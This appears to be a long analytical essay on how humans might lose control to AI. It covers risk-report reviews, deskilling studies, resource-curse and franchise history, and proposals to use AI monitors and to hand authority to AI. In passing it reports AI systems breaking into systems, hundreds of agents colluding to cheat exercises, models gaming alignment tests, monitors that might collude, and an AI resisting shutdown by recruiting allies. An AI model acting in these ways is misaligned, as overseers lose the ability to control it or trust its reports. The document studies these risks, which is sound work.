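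In August, Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's outside review of it, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but changed none of its conclusions.

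This finding is reassuring about July 2026 but worrying about later years. If models are safe because they are weak, the risk can grow with every new model while the evidence companies collect looks the same. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

Companies try to deal with this by setting thresholds in advance that trigger extra precautions when a model reaches them. But people have to agree on when a model has reached one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded in November that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had not thought they had crossed it. An early warning is much less useful if experts still disagree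 four months later about whether the threshold was crossed.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, thinks the problem extends beyond one company. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to do well on those tests.

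People who see the same event can also disagree about what it means. Anthropic told Congress that the incidents involving Claude were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence that the model had the wrong goals. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it later retreated from this position. There was a misconfiguration, and Claude did break into the systems it reached. Anyone with a reason to carry on as before can usually find a similar explanation for a warning, and for a small incident the explanation may be correct.

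### Giving up judgement and skill

If the loss is gradual, a security team will have no single incident to detect. But researchers should be able to measure whether people are handing over their judgement to AI or losing the skills they would need to take a task back.

The best-known study of lost skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025). It followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight suspicious spots during colonoscopies. The study compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

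Doctors who had got used to the AI may have looked less carefully without it. But the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods. The number of examinations at the centres, including those done with AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, and doctors in a hurry may find less. Three months is also too short to tell whether the change would last.

Still, no individual doctor could have noticed it. In the second period, each doctor did an average of about 34 examinations without AI. A doctor would find adenomas in about ten of them at the old rate and about eight at the new rate, but chance alone often moves the number by two or three. The decline became visible only because hospitals routinely record this rate, somebody pooled the results of 19 doctors, and the doctors still did some examinations without AI. A hospital that used AI every time would have no rate without AI to compare.

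The largest study of judgement is *Who's in Charge?*, which Anthropic published in January 2026. It used Claude to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude by how likely they were to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, a user might ask whether a partner is manipulative and accept Claude's confident verdict, or send an emotional message exactly as Claude wrote it.

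| What the conversation might distort | How often the potential was severe |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Judgements of value | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 |

These rates are low, but an assistant that held 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 a day in the first row. Milder cases were much more common, at roughly one in 50 to one in 70. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm also became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, though the study could not establish why. The study covers one company's product and mostly measures the potential for harm, because researchers cannot see what users did after the conversation.

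Most troubling, users rated these conversations higher than ordinary ones. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted on Claude's words and regretted it, but people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations highly. A company that trained its models on such ratings would be rewarding them for conversations that seemed to leave users with false beliefs.

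Experiments published in the same month can provide better evidence about cause. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library and let a random half use an AI assistant. Those with AI finished only slightly faster, a difference that could be due to chance. They then scored 50% on a quiz about the library, against 67% for the others. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write the code. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave more than 1,300 people reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot that was secretly set up to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Compared with people who had no chatbot, they did about 25 percentage points better when it was right and 15 points worse when it was wrong. Having the chatbot also made them more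 confident, even though it was often wrong.

None of this shows a society losing the ability to steer itself. The experiments lasted an hour or so, and a programmer who learned one library badly can learn it again. People have also handed skills to machines before without harm, and few regret losing the ability to do long division quickly. But in all these studies, the people affected were badly placed to notice, and someone else had to measure them without the machine.

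People can notice a gradual loss of skill and respond to it if they monitor it. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, after flight data showed more errors in manual handling. Aviation has detailed records, a regulator that reads them, and crashes that make problems hard to ignore. It is harder to think of equivalents for a ministry whose officials have stopped forming their own views on policy.

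### Resistance and the social singularity

Kulveit and colleagues expect that even if people noticed they were losing influence, they would find it increasingly hard to do anything about it. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that scenarios like theirs leave out most of what people would do. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that their account and Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" include feedback that makes things worse, where lost jobs lead to lost influence and then to more lost jobs. They include little feedback in the other direction, where losing jobs makes people angry enough to organise and stop the process.

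Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, form groups and fight rather than just look on, and he expects some to fight on the side of AI. Workers, investors and towns that live off the AI industry could become "AI-loyalists", opposed by a resistance movement of people who have lost jobs or independence. He also thinks AI might displace people at very different speeds in different places, because the European Union has strong traditions of job protection and regulation, and China's ruling party can control how companies use AI.

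Jedlička also proposes that merely expecting a technological singularity, a point at which AI advances too fast for people to keep up, could cause a sudden break in society before the singularity itself. He calls this break a social singularity and compares it to a bank run, in which customers who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Expecting a technological singularity could also prevent it, if people who expected AI to take over stopped anyone from building it. To count as a social singularity, the reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protests and delays alone do not qualify.

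Such a break would be hard to predict, even for those taking part. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose work Jedlička cites, gave an example in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In a crowd of 100, one person will riot unprompted, another will join if one person is rioting, another if two are, and so on up to 99, so everyone ends up rioting. If the person who needed one companion is replaced with somebody who needs two, the first person riots alone, even though the two crowds would look the same in an opinion poll.

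### The Luddites and Captain Swing

Jedlička's main evidence that people resist is historical. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots, which began in 1830. He concedes that the direct effect was often short-lived, and says he uses history to suggest possibilities, not to predict.

The Luddites mostly lost. Parliament made breaking machines punishable by death in 1812, the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties, and a court in York had 17 men hanged in January 1813. The Luddites in Nottinghamshire broke knitting frames of a kind that had existed for two centuries, and their quarrel was about wages and shoddy goods. This fits Jedlička's remark that people usually rebel against the conditions an invention helps to create rather than the invention itself.

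Courts had 19 Swing rioters hanged and sentenced about 500 to transportation, mostly to Australia. But *Captain Swing* (1969), by the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, concludes that the riots held back threshing machines in much of southern England for years and were the most effective machine-breaking of the nineteenth century. Farmers lost little money by giving up the machines, because labour was cheap and a labourer whom a machine put out of work in winter had to live on poor relief, which the farmers helped to pay for. A company that saves nine tenths of its costs by using AI would have far more reason to resist pressure to give it up.

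The riots may also have influenced politics. Aidt and Franck's *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015) found that places near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. Parliament extended the vote the following year, though not to farm labourers.

These cases support Jedlička's complaint that a scenario without conflict is missing something. They give less support to the idea that resistance would succeed. They give hardly any to the social singularity, because the Luddites and the Swing rioters reacted to machines that had already arrived. The year 2026 is a better test of whether people act on what they expect AI to do.

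### The politics of 2026

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that would let people "deliberately pace" automated AI development. AI did not yet run such development on its own, so the signatories were acting on what they expected to happen.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, November 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown the same month, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in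 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The public broadly favored caution. AP-NORC published a poll in October 2026 under the heading *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The Pew Research Center had already found in 2025 that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021. In a Gallup survey that year, 80% wanted rules for AI safety even if they slowed development. But these polls do not measure what people would give up for a slower pace, or whether the issue would change their vote. Many of those who want AI to slow down presumably use it every week.

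By Jedlička's definition, this did not yet amount to a social singularity, because AI development had not clearly changed course. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic did report slowing some of their training after the incidents. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of its model Astra, whose hacking ability had crossed a threshold. X-Risk Daily also reports that eleven days later OpenAI promised to slow model development more generally while it overhauled its research systems. But by mid-November the company had released Astra and then an improved version. In October, METR still found Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as before.

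Expectations can also speed up AI development. Investors who believed that AI would transform the economy put about $81 billion into Anthropic in November, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Jedlička says that people who anticipate a singularity may speed it up, slow it down or prevent it. His idea is hard to test because it can attribute a slowdown in AI to anticipation and the lack of one to ignored warnings. He does not say how large a reaction would have to be or under what conditions to expect one, and he acknowledges that the framework is not a complete predictive model.

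### Wanting to act and being able to

By late 2026, plenty of people had noticed the danger and many of them wanted to act, but they disagreed about what to do. Sanders wants a ban, Amodei wants a managed pace, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). As of early December, the Sanders bill had not become law. An Anthropic draft bill that leaked in the autumn would have overridden much existing state law, and Mowshowitz was not sure it was better than nothing.

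The companies are much like the two firms that would both gain from an agreement but lose by acting alone. Nathan Calvin, whose criticism of Anthropic Mowshowitz reports, points out that the company has dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot show that its models are safe. Amodei replied that the company needs flexibility and that it can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the front. Even if he is right, a company that has to stay at the front cannot slow down much on its own.

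In July 2026 people still had the means to stop what had gone wrong, but they lacked time. AISI ended all its runs in an hour, and California can take OpenAI to court. Governments could give people more time to act. A 90-day wait before using a stronger model would have been just long enough for the Senate to hold its hearing on the July incidents, but too short for Anthropic to find the January incident.

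Timing matters just as much for a gradual loss. Suppose people's influence starts at 100 and falls steadily, and they can no longer force a change once it is below 40. Suppose also that a law stops the decline seven years after they start to act, the time the slow legislature in the earlier example took to debate its law and make it work. The table shows the fastest decline they could stop in time.

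| When people start to act | Fastest decline they can stop |
|---|---|
| At 95, because they expect worse to come | 7.9 points a year |
| At 70, when the loss is obvious | 4.3 points a year |
| At 50, because life is comfortable until then | 1.4 points a year |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the disagreement between Jedlička and Kulveit et al. matters. Jedlička expects people to react early, perhaps before they have lost anything. In Kulveit et al.'s scenario, cheap goods and helpful machines could delay the reaction, while each time AI replaces people, their reaction becomes less likely to succeed. Both could be right about different countries. Jedlička himself thinks events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time until unrest erupts seemingly out of nowhere, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades.

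If people could go from full control to none within a few weeks, any reaction to the loss itself would come too late. They would have to act on expectation alone, while the systems that worried them still seemed to be behaving well and most of the evidence was open to dispute.

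## Whether people can keep control once they are not needed

If AI makes people unnecessary, they might still keep control through votes, property and law. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) doubt that these would keep people in control for long. Their argument resembles the one about implicit alignment but focuses on money. They argue that organisations that earn their income from AI lose the incentive to spend any of it on people.

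Drago and Laine think states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money as workers, customers and taxpayers, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. They expect AI to remove the first reason step by step. Companies stop hiring junior staff, then lay them off, and later replace managers. Income moves from workers to the owners of AI, chips, energy and land, who become the main taxpayers and customers. A government that still spends heavily on its people then risks falling behind one that spends the money on data centres.

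Suppose a government spends $12,000 educating a child, and the schooling raises the child's lifetime earnings by $60,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $18,000, a profit of $6,000. If AI halves the gain in earnings, the government gets back $9,000 and loses $3,000. Parents can still vote to fund the school, so whether people keep control depends on whether they could still threaten those in power once their work no longer brought in money.

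Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Norway is among the world's most democratic countries and Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, so a government's revenue sources indicate how tempted it is to neglect people better than they predict whether it will.

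### What oil money does to governments

The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poor citizens and bad governments. Drago and Laine borrow a comparison from political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both desperately poor in the 1970s. A single autocrat then ruled each for decades, and each received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell from 263 to only 109.

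Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan, for example, came to power during a rebellion, and his subjects got clinics and schools but no power to remove him. Drago and Laine doubt that even the threat of revolt would work against a ruler with advanced AI, who could detect most conspiracies and put down an uprising with drones.

The best-known statistical study, Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. It found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic five years later, after allowing for income, religion and earlier level of democracy. Ross found some support for three explanations: oil governments can tax little and spend freely, which leaves citizens with fewer grievances; they can afford more repression; and oil wealth does not draw people into the education and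 specialised jobs that help them organise.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that something else might make a country both undemocratic and dependent on oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed countries over time, with data going back as far as 1800, and compared them with similar countries that had few resources. Countries did not become less democratic as they relied more on resources, and in many of the tests they became more democratic.

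Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that treating the long period as a whole obscured a turning point. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry, and Haber and Menaldo's own data show that from about 1980 oil made a transition to democracy less likely. That timing fits Drago and Laine's argument, which is about who collects the money. But Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes, in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015), found that oil kept dictatorships in place mainly by protecting them from rival dictators.

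So an independent income probably makes some rulers harder to remove, but there is little evidence that it destroys a working democracy. Drago and Laine themselves cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. This is encouraging for countries that are already democracies when the AI money arrives. But Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and staff the army, so its example doesn't show whether a democracy would survive without that need.

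Qatar comes closer, because migrants make up roughly nine tenths of its workforce and the economy could manage without most of its citizens' labour. The citizens are rich but have little say in government. Qatar held its first national legislative election in 2021 and abolished such elections by referendum in 2024. The migrants have even less say, even though the country would stop working without them.

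### Why rulers shared the vote

Elites once had the vote largely to themselves, and researchers disagree about why they shared it. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites who feared revolution could not simply give the poor money, because the poor could not trust the rich to keep paying once the danger had passed. The vote gave the poor a way to keep claiming a share of the wealth.

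Suppose the poor would gain 20 a year from a revolt, and the elite can afford to pay them at most 50 in any year but will pay only when a revolt is possible.

| How often the poor could revolt | Most they can expect in payments, per year | What it takes to prevent a revolt |
|---|---|---|
| Every second year | 25 | Payments |
| One year in ten | 5 | The vote |
| Never | 0 | Nothing |

If the poor can often threaten revolt, the elite can placate them with payments, because the poor can expect to force more payments later. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why imperial Germany, where workers were well organised, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy. If the threat is rare, the elite has to make a lasting concession, such as democracy. If AI made revolt impossible, the elite would not need to concede anything.

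That last row describes people who do not yet have the vote. Where people already have it, somebody has to take it away. That is difficult while judges, officials and soldiers can refuse to help, but AI could replace all of them.

The evidence supports this theory more for poor men than for women. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen, in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), found that between 1820 and 1938 European countries were more likely to widen the vote after revolutions nearby. Adam Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), a worldwide study, also found that unrest helped poorer men get the vote, but that parties gave it to women largely to win their support. A party can therefore need people as voters even when nobody needs their labour. But this kind of relevance lasts only while elections decide who governs, so it cannot protect elections themselves.

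Another theory is that rulers shared power because they needed soldiers. Drago and Laine trace the pattern to the ancient world. Bronze was so scarce that it could equip only a small elite of chariot warriors, who dominated everyone else. Iron could arm a large part of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. In 1918, after four years of war, Britain gave nearly all men the vote, including servicemen as young as 19. The theory fits Russia and New Zealand less well. Russia introduced universal conscription in 1874 but had no parliament until 1906, and New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers.

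People can keep a right after the need that helped create it has gone, at least while they are still needed for other things. The need for mass armies helped create the right to vote, but Americans kept that right when their armed forces shrank. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railways made huge armies possible in the nineteenth century and that precision weapons made them less useful in the late twentieth. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and now has fewer than half as many troops as in 1968.

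### Pensioners, heirs and serfs

Pensioners show that a large group can have power without being needed. They do no paid work, yet in many countries they are among the voters politicians fear most. In 2020 about three quarters of Americans aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with half of those aged 18 to 24. But working people pay for pensions, and police, judges and nurses provide most of what pensioners rely on. These workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. The example therefore doesn't show that people could have power if none of them were needed.

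Children have less control than pensioners but are well protected. Viviana Zelizer's *Pricing the Priceless Child* (1985) describes how American children went from useful workers to economically worthless between the 1870s and the 1930s, while adults came to value children's lives far more. Children's lives improved as their labour mattered less, but the adults who protected them also made their decisions, so this is another case of people faring well without having control.

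Heirs and shareholders are better counterexamples because they can dismiss the people who do the work. They are safe partly because the same laws protect other people, so a government that seized idle heirs' shares would also frighten entrepreneurs and lenders. Robin Hanson applied this reasoning to machines in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), arguing that if intelligent machines relied on contracts and property to deal with one another, they would hesitate to rob humans, much as working people do not band together to rob the retired.

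Hanson's argument works only if robbing people would make other owners feel unsafe. Medieval English kings protected the country's Jews, whose moneylending they taxed heavily. By 1290 those taxes had ruined much of the community. That year Edward I expelled all the Jews from England, and Parliament granted him a very large tax. Religious hatred was part of the reason for the expulsion, but the king also lost little revenue by it, and Christian landowners had no reason to think they would be next. A law that took property from idle humans but not from AI-run companies could likewise leave other owners feeling safe.

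Rights can also survive for generations without a purpose and then disappear quickly. In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), Alexis de Tocqueville argued that French nobles had gradually lost their role in governing the countryside long before 1789 but kept their tax privileges, which made them hated. The revolutionaries abolished those privileges and hereditary nobility within a year.

Serfs had little control even though their labour was needed, and that need may even have been the reason they had so little. Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) that landowners have the strongest motive to force workers to stay when land is plentiful and workers are scarce. English labourers gained from the shortage of workers after the plague of 1348, but over the following centuries lords in much of eastern Europe tightened their control over peasants. The historian Robert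 Brenner (1976) attributed the difference largely to how well peasants in each region could organise.

### When machines enforce the rules

A vote or a property title depends on the people who enforce it. Yahya Jammeh lost Gambia's presidential election in December 2016 and refused to leave. He went into exile the following month, after West African troops had entered the country and his own army chief had said his soldiers would not fight. An army of machines could refuse to fight for a defeated president only if someone had designed it to.

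Drago and Laine are unsure whether automated armies would make coups easier. A plotter would need fewer people to cooperate, but software can restrict who may give orders more strictly than custom does. Whoever can change that software would then hold the power that soldiers have now.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents should refuse to break the law, even when a government tells them to. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, shares their worry in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) but doubts that an AI system's good character can prevent a seizure of power. He warns that AI tax officials told to pursue a government's opponents would not leak the order or resign, but he does not want AI to decide when to leak state secrets. A system on a classified network cannot read the news, so it may lack the information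 to recognize what it is taking part in. Armed forces will also press for models that refuse less.

Barak would rather give courts, legislatures, journalists and citizens powerful AI to watch the government. An AI monitor can read every document and then have its memory erased, so it could inspect secrets that no human outsider is allowed to see. He admits that legislatures and courts have been much slower than the executive to adopt AI. Even if a monitor found an abuse, someone would still have to make the government stop.

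Keeping control is harder if people cannot tell who is breaking the rules. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a November lecture in which Paul Christiano said that an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and set people with different goals against one another. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company.

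Barak trusts voting more than Drago and Laine do. He thinks a permanent underclass is untenable while democracy lasts, because voters of both main American parties dislike AI and a government would have to respond if AI hurt most of them. His argument is persuasive when applied to citizens of a democracy with large AI companies to tax. But Drago and Laine point out that states would struggle to extend an income to foreigners. People in countries without such companies also cannot vote in the countries that have them.

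Property protects only people who own some, and it can protect them less over time even if nobody takes it. Suppose all wealth earns 10% a year, but a family spends 3 percentage points of that while AI-run companies reinvest everything. The family's wealth grows by 7% a year, but after 30 years its share of all wealth has fallen by more than half. That matters little for living comfortably, but a great deal if influence depends on outbidding others.

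Competition between states threatens all these protections. Drago and Laine cite *Anarchy as Architect* (McInnes et al., 2024), in which states can choose only arrangements that let them survive against rivals. In this model, a new technology can make kinder societies possible and still leave people worse off, because it makes harsher ones more competitive. A country that insists on human judges and commanders might be unable to compete with one that does not.

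Barak is less troubled by competition between companies. In *All Watched Over* (2026), he argues that markets need not force people to cede control, because an economy is ultimately about what humans value. If buyers prefer companies with people in charge, those companies may do well even if they are slower. His argument is weaker when the customers are AI-run companies, and it hardly applies to armies.

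### An AI delegate for everyone

As part of their remedy, Drago and Laine propose AI that answers to individual users. Such an AI could read every bill before a legislature, find a million people who share its user's objection, and negotiate for all of them. This would remove a long-standing obstacle to collective action, which is that organising takes more time than most people have.

A delegate cannot enforce what it negotiates, though. It needs courts to uphold the agreement and whoever runs its computers to keep it switched on. If the company or ministry it is bargaining with runs those computers, its client is like someone whose lawyer works for the other side. Delegates would be safer on computers owned by their users, or run by a public body under rules no single ministry could change.

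Competition would also give some people better delegates than others. Barak worries about a split between the "compute rich" and the "compute poor" if companies keep scarce computing power for their most profitable customers. A country could guarantee everyone a minimum amount of computing power, but it would have to keep raising that minimum as the richest users bought more. Drago and Laine are hopeful about tools that help people coordinate, but they expect AI to replace workers before these tools and the institutions to use them are ready.

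### Keeping aligned AI ahead

Under Barak's broader proposal, people would not need to be useful to keep control. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak wants people to use AI to monitor and control other AI, and to keep aligned systems far enough ahead that misaligned ones can never endanger the world. People would then keep control by commanding the strongest systems, much as a government does today by commanding the strongest army.

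The proposal depends on monitors that do not collude with the systems they watch. Barak thinks current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that they may cheat at a task or ignore obvious limits but do not secretly pursue unrelated goals. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he says AI has arguably outgrown reliable human supervision, and that being able to use models to monitor one another may be the most important good news about AI safety so far.

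Suppose a monitor catches 80% of dangerous actions. If three monitors make independent mistakes, together they miss only 0.8%. But if there is a 5% chance that all the monitors are colluding with the system, the expected share missed rises to about 5.8%, and adding more monitors cannot bring it below 5%. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 are mixed evidence on whether monitors would collude. The agents were trying to pass their exercises, which fits Barak's description, but hundreds of them cooperated to do it. Monitors that shared an interest with those agents might have cooperated too.

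Barak also argues that misalignment will probably either grow or shrink as AI improves. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* explains why growing misalignment could be hard to reverse. People need AI's help to supervise AI, so if supervision falls too far behind, they lose the help they would need to catch up.

Suppose that the share of faulty AI systems would double with each generation if nobody checked them. A randomly chosen system from the current generation checks each new one. A sound checker catches and repairs 70% of the faulty systems it sees, and a faulty checker lets them all through. If m is the faulty share now, the share in the next generation is

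2m × [1 − 0.7(1 − m)]

up to a maximum of 100%.

| Generation | Starting at 20% faulty | Starting at 40% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 18% | 46% |
| 2 | 15% | 58% |
| 3 | 12% | 82% |
| 4 | 9% | 100% |

The tipping point is about 29%. Below it the monitors gradually repair the whole population, and above it they stop being useful. The numbers are invented, and in practice nobody would know exactly where the tipping point was or which side of it they were on.

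The size of the lead defenders need also depends on the kind of attack. Barak wants well-intentioned actors to have more computing power than bad ones. If defenders have ten times as much, they should win wherever defence takes less than ten times as much computing power as attack. He expects AI to favour defenders in computer security but is less sure about biological weapons. His earlier post *Six thoughts on AI safety* considers a world where most AI systems are aligned and a few are not. One reader commented that his case that humanity could survive a misaligned superintelligence was missing a lot.

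Competition is the plan's greatest weakness. A developer that spends a fifth of its computing power on monitoring has less left to improve its models, and a rival that skips the monitoring could overtake it. Mowshowitz says that the plan would need a cap on how fast AI improves, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz also says that Barak himself expects people to lose control quickly on the current path. Barak has written that alignment is improving too slowly for what is at stake and that governments show no sign of getting ready.

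If the plan succeeded, aligned AI would hold most of the means of force. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* raises what it calls the King Lear problem. Shakespeare's king divided his kingdom according to how well his daughters spoke of him while he still ruled, and found out how they would treat him only after he had given it away. As with Bostrom's treacherous turn, an AI system's good behaviour before it held power would be weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards. Barak answers in *All Watched Over* that no one, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence. Dividing the systems among many owners would help, unless the systems had more in common with one another than with their owners.

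### What being needed adds

Being needed does not guarantee control, as serfs and Qatar's migrant workers show. A group can also have control without being needed, as pensioners and shareholders do, at least while other people are still needed. No society has tested whether people could keep control once nobody was needed, so that question is open, but there is no obvious reason why it should be impossible. A population that reliably commanded the machines that enforce its laws could go on governing itself without doing any work.

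Relevance still differs from other safeguards because it does not need outside enforcement. Workers can withhold their labor by staying at home, without a court or an army to back them. Rulers can punish strikers, but they cannot get the work done by decree. Votes, property, delegates and monitors all need something else to enforce them. If AI does the enforcing, they all depend on the AI continuing to obey the public, and one group that gained command of the AI could override them all at once.

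History suggests that people need leverage more to win rights than to keep them. Poor men mostly got the vote when they could threaten those who already had it, and in the United States they kept it after the mass army ended. Democracies that want machines to uphold elections and property rights would therefore do best to build those protections, and test whether they can restrain the government in power, while soldiers and officials can still refuse orders.

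## Whether relevance, control or welfare matters most

Votes, courts and soldiers who can refuse orders protect people from bad rulers. An AI system that reliably wanted the best for everyone might make this protection unnecessary, and some people in the AI industry think humanity should give such a system lasting authority. Critics call this view "handoverism". Few people outside the industry had heard of it before the autumn of 2026, when the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, defended handover in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026) and leaders of OpenAI publicly opposed it. The dispute is easiest to judge if we first assume that developers can make AI benevolent, then ask what people would still lose.

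### Government as a service

Alexander compares government to a service provider. People judge a water company by its water, and few want to help run it. If government is similar, elections are a way to get good service from officials who might otherwise be lazy or cruel. The economist Amartya Sen's best-known argument for democracy has this form. He observed that no working democracy with a free press has had a major famine, because a government that faces voters and newspapers has strong reasons to prevent one. An AI ruler that cared about hungry people would not need elections or a free press to give it a reason to prevent famine.

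Alexander describes five versions of AI authority, which the investor Parekh (2026) lists in a newsletter piece, *AI*, as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The first name presumably refers to Kemal Atatürk, whose one-party rule built a Turkish republic that later held competitive elections. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. An AI version would presumably let people run most of their own affairs but have a monopoly on force.

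Alexander seems to favour the last version, according to *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026). If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he writes, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". He suggests simply prompting it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

Teslo considers *AI 2040* the most concrete account of a handover. The AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, published it in July 2026 as a recommendation. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this "the least bad plan we currently know of". An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that handover was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and that it was much better than everyone dying.

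The comparison with a service provider partly fails because customers can keep a company honest by leaving or complaining, as the economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who dislike their electricity supplier can often switch to another, but an AI that governed the whole world would have no competitors, and after a handover it would not have to listen to complaints. Only its goodwill would keep the service good, so Alexander's proposal depends entirely on people being right that the AI is aligned.

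It also matters who has to be satisfied. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), the programmer Vitalik Buterin criticises another of Alexander's essays, which favours letting safety-minded companies race ahead, make their AI as safe as they can, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin asks what the world would be like if everyone who felt sure they were right behaved this way. He thinks that forcing one's own idea of justice on others can become "indistinguishable from selfishness".

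### Keeping the last word

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, believes that much of the industry already expects machines to run companies and governments. He criticizes this expectation in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture that gives his own views and not necessarily OpenAI's. The Harvard Crimson (2026), in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, quotes him telling the audience, "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy," and reports his explanation that the consensus exists because "people share the intuition that it is inevitable", even if they don't think it is good.

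Ball would object to AI governing people even if it governed well. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), he wrote that no amount of scientific discovery or economic growth would be worth the loss of people's long-run autonomy. He wants human institutions to keep directing world affairs, although they may have to change in ways that would seem alien today. He also wants any high-stakes action by an AI system that affects bystanders' safety or property to be traceable to a responsible person or an organisation that people control.

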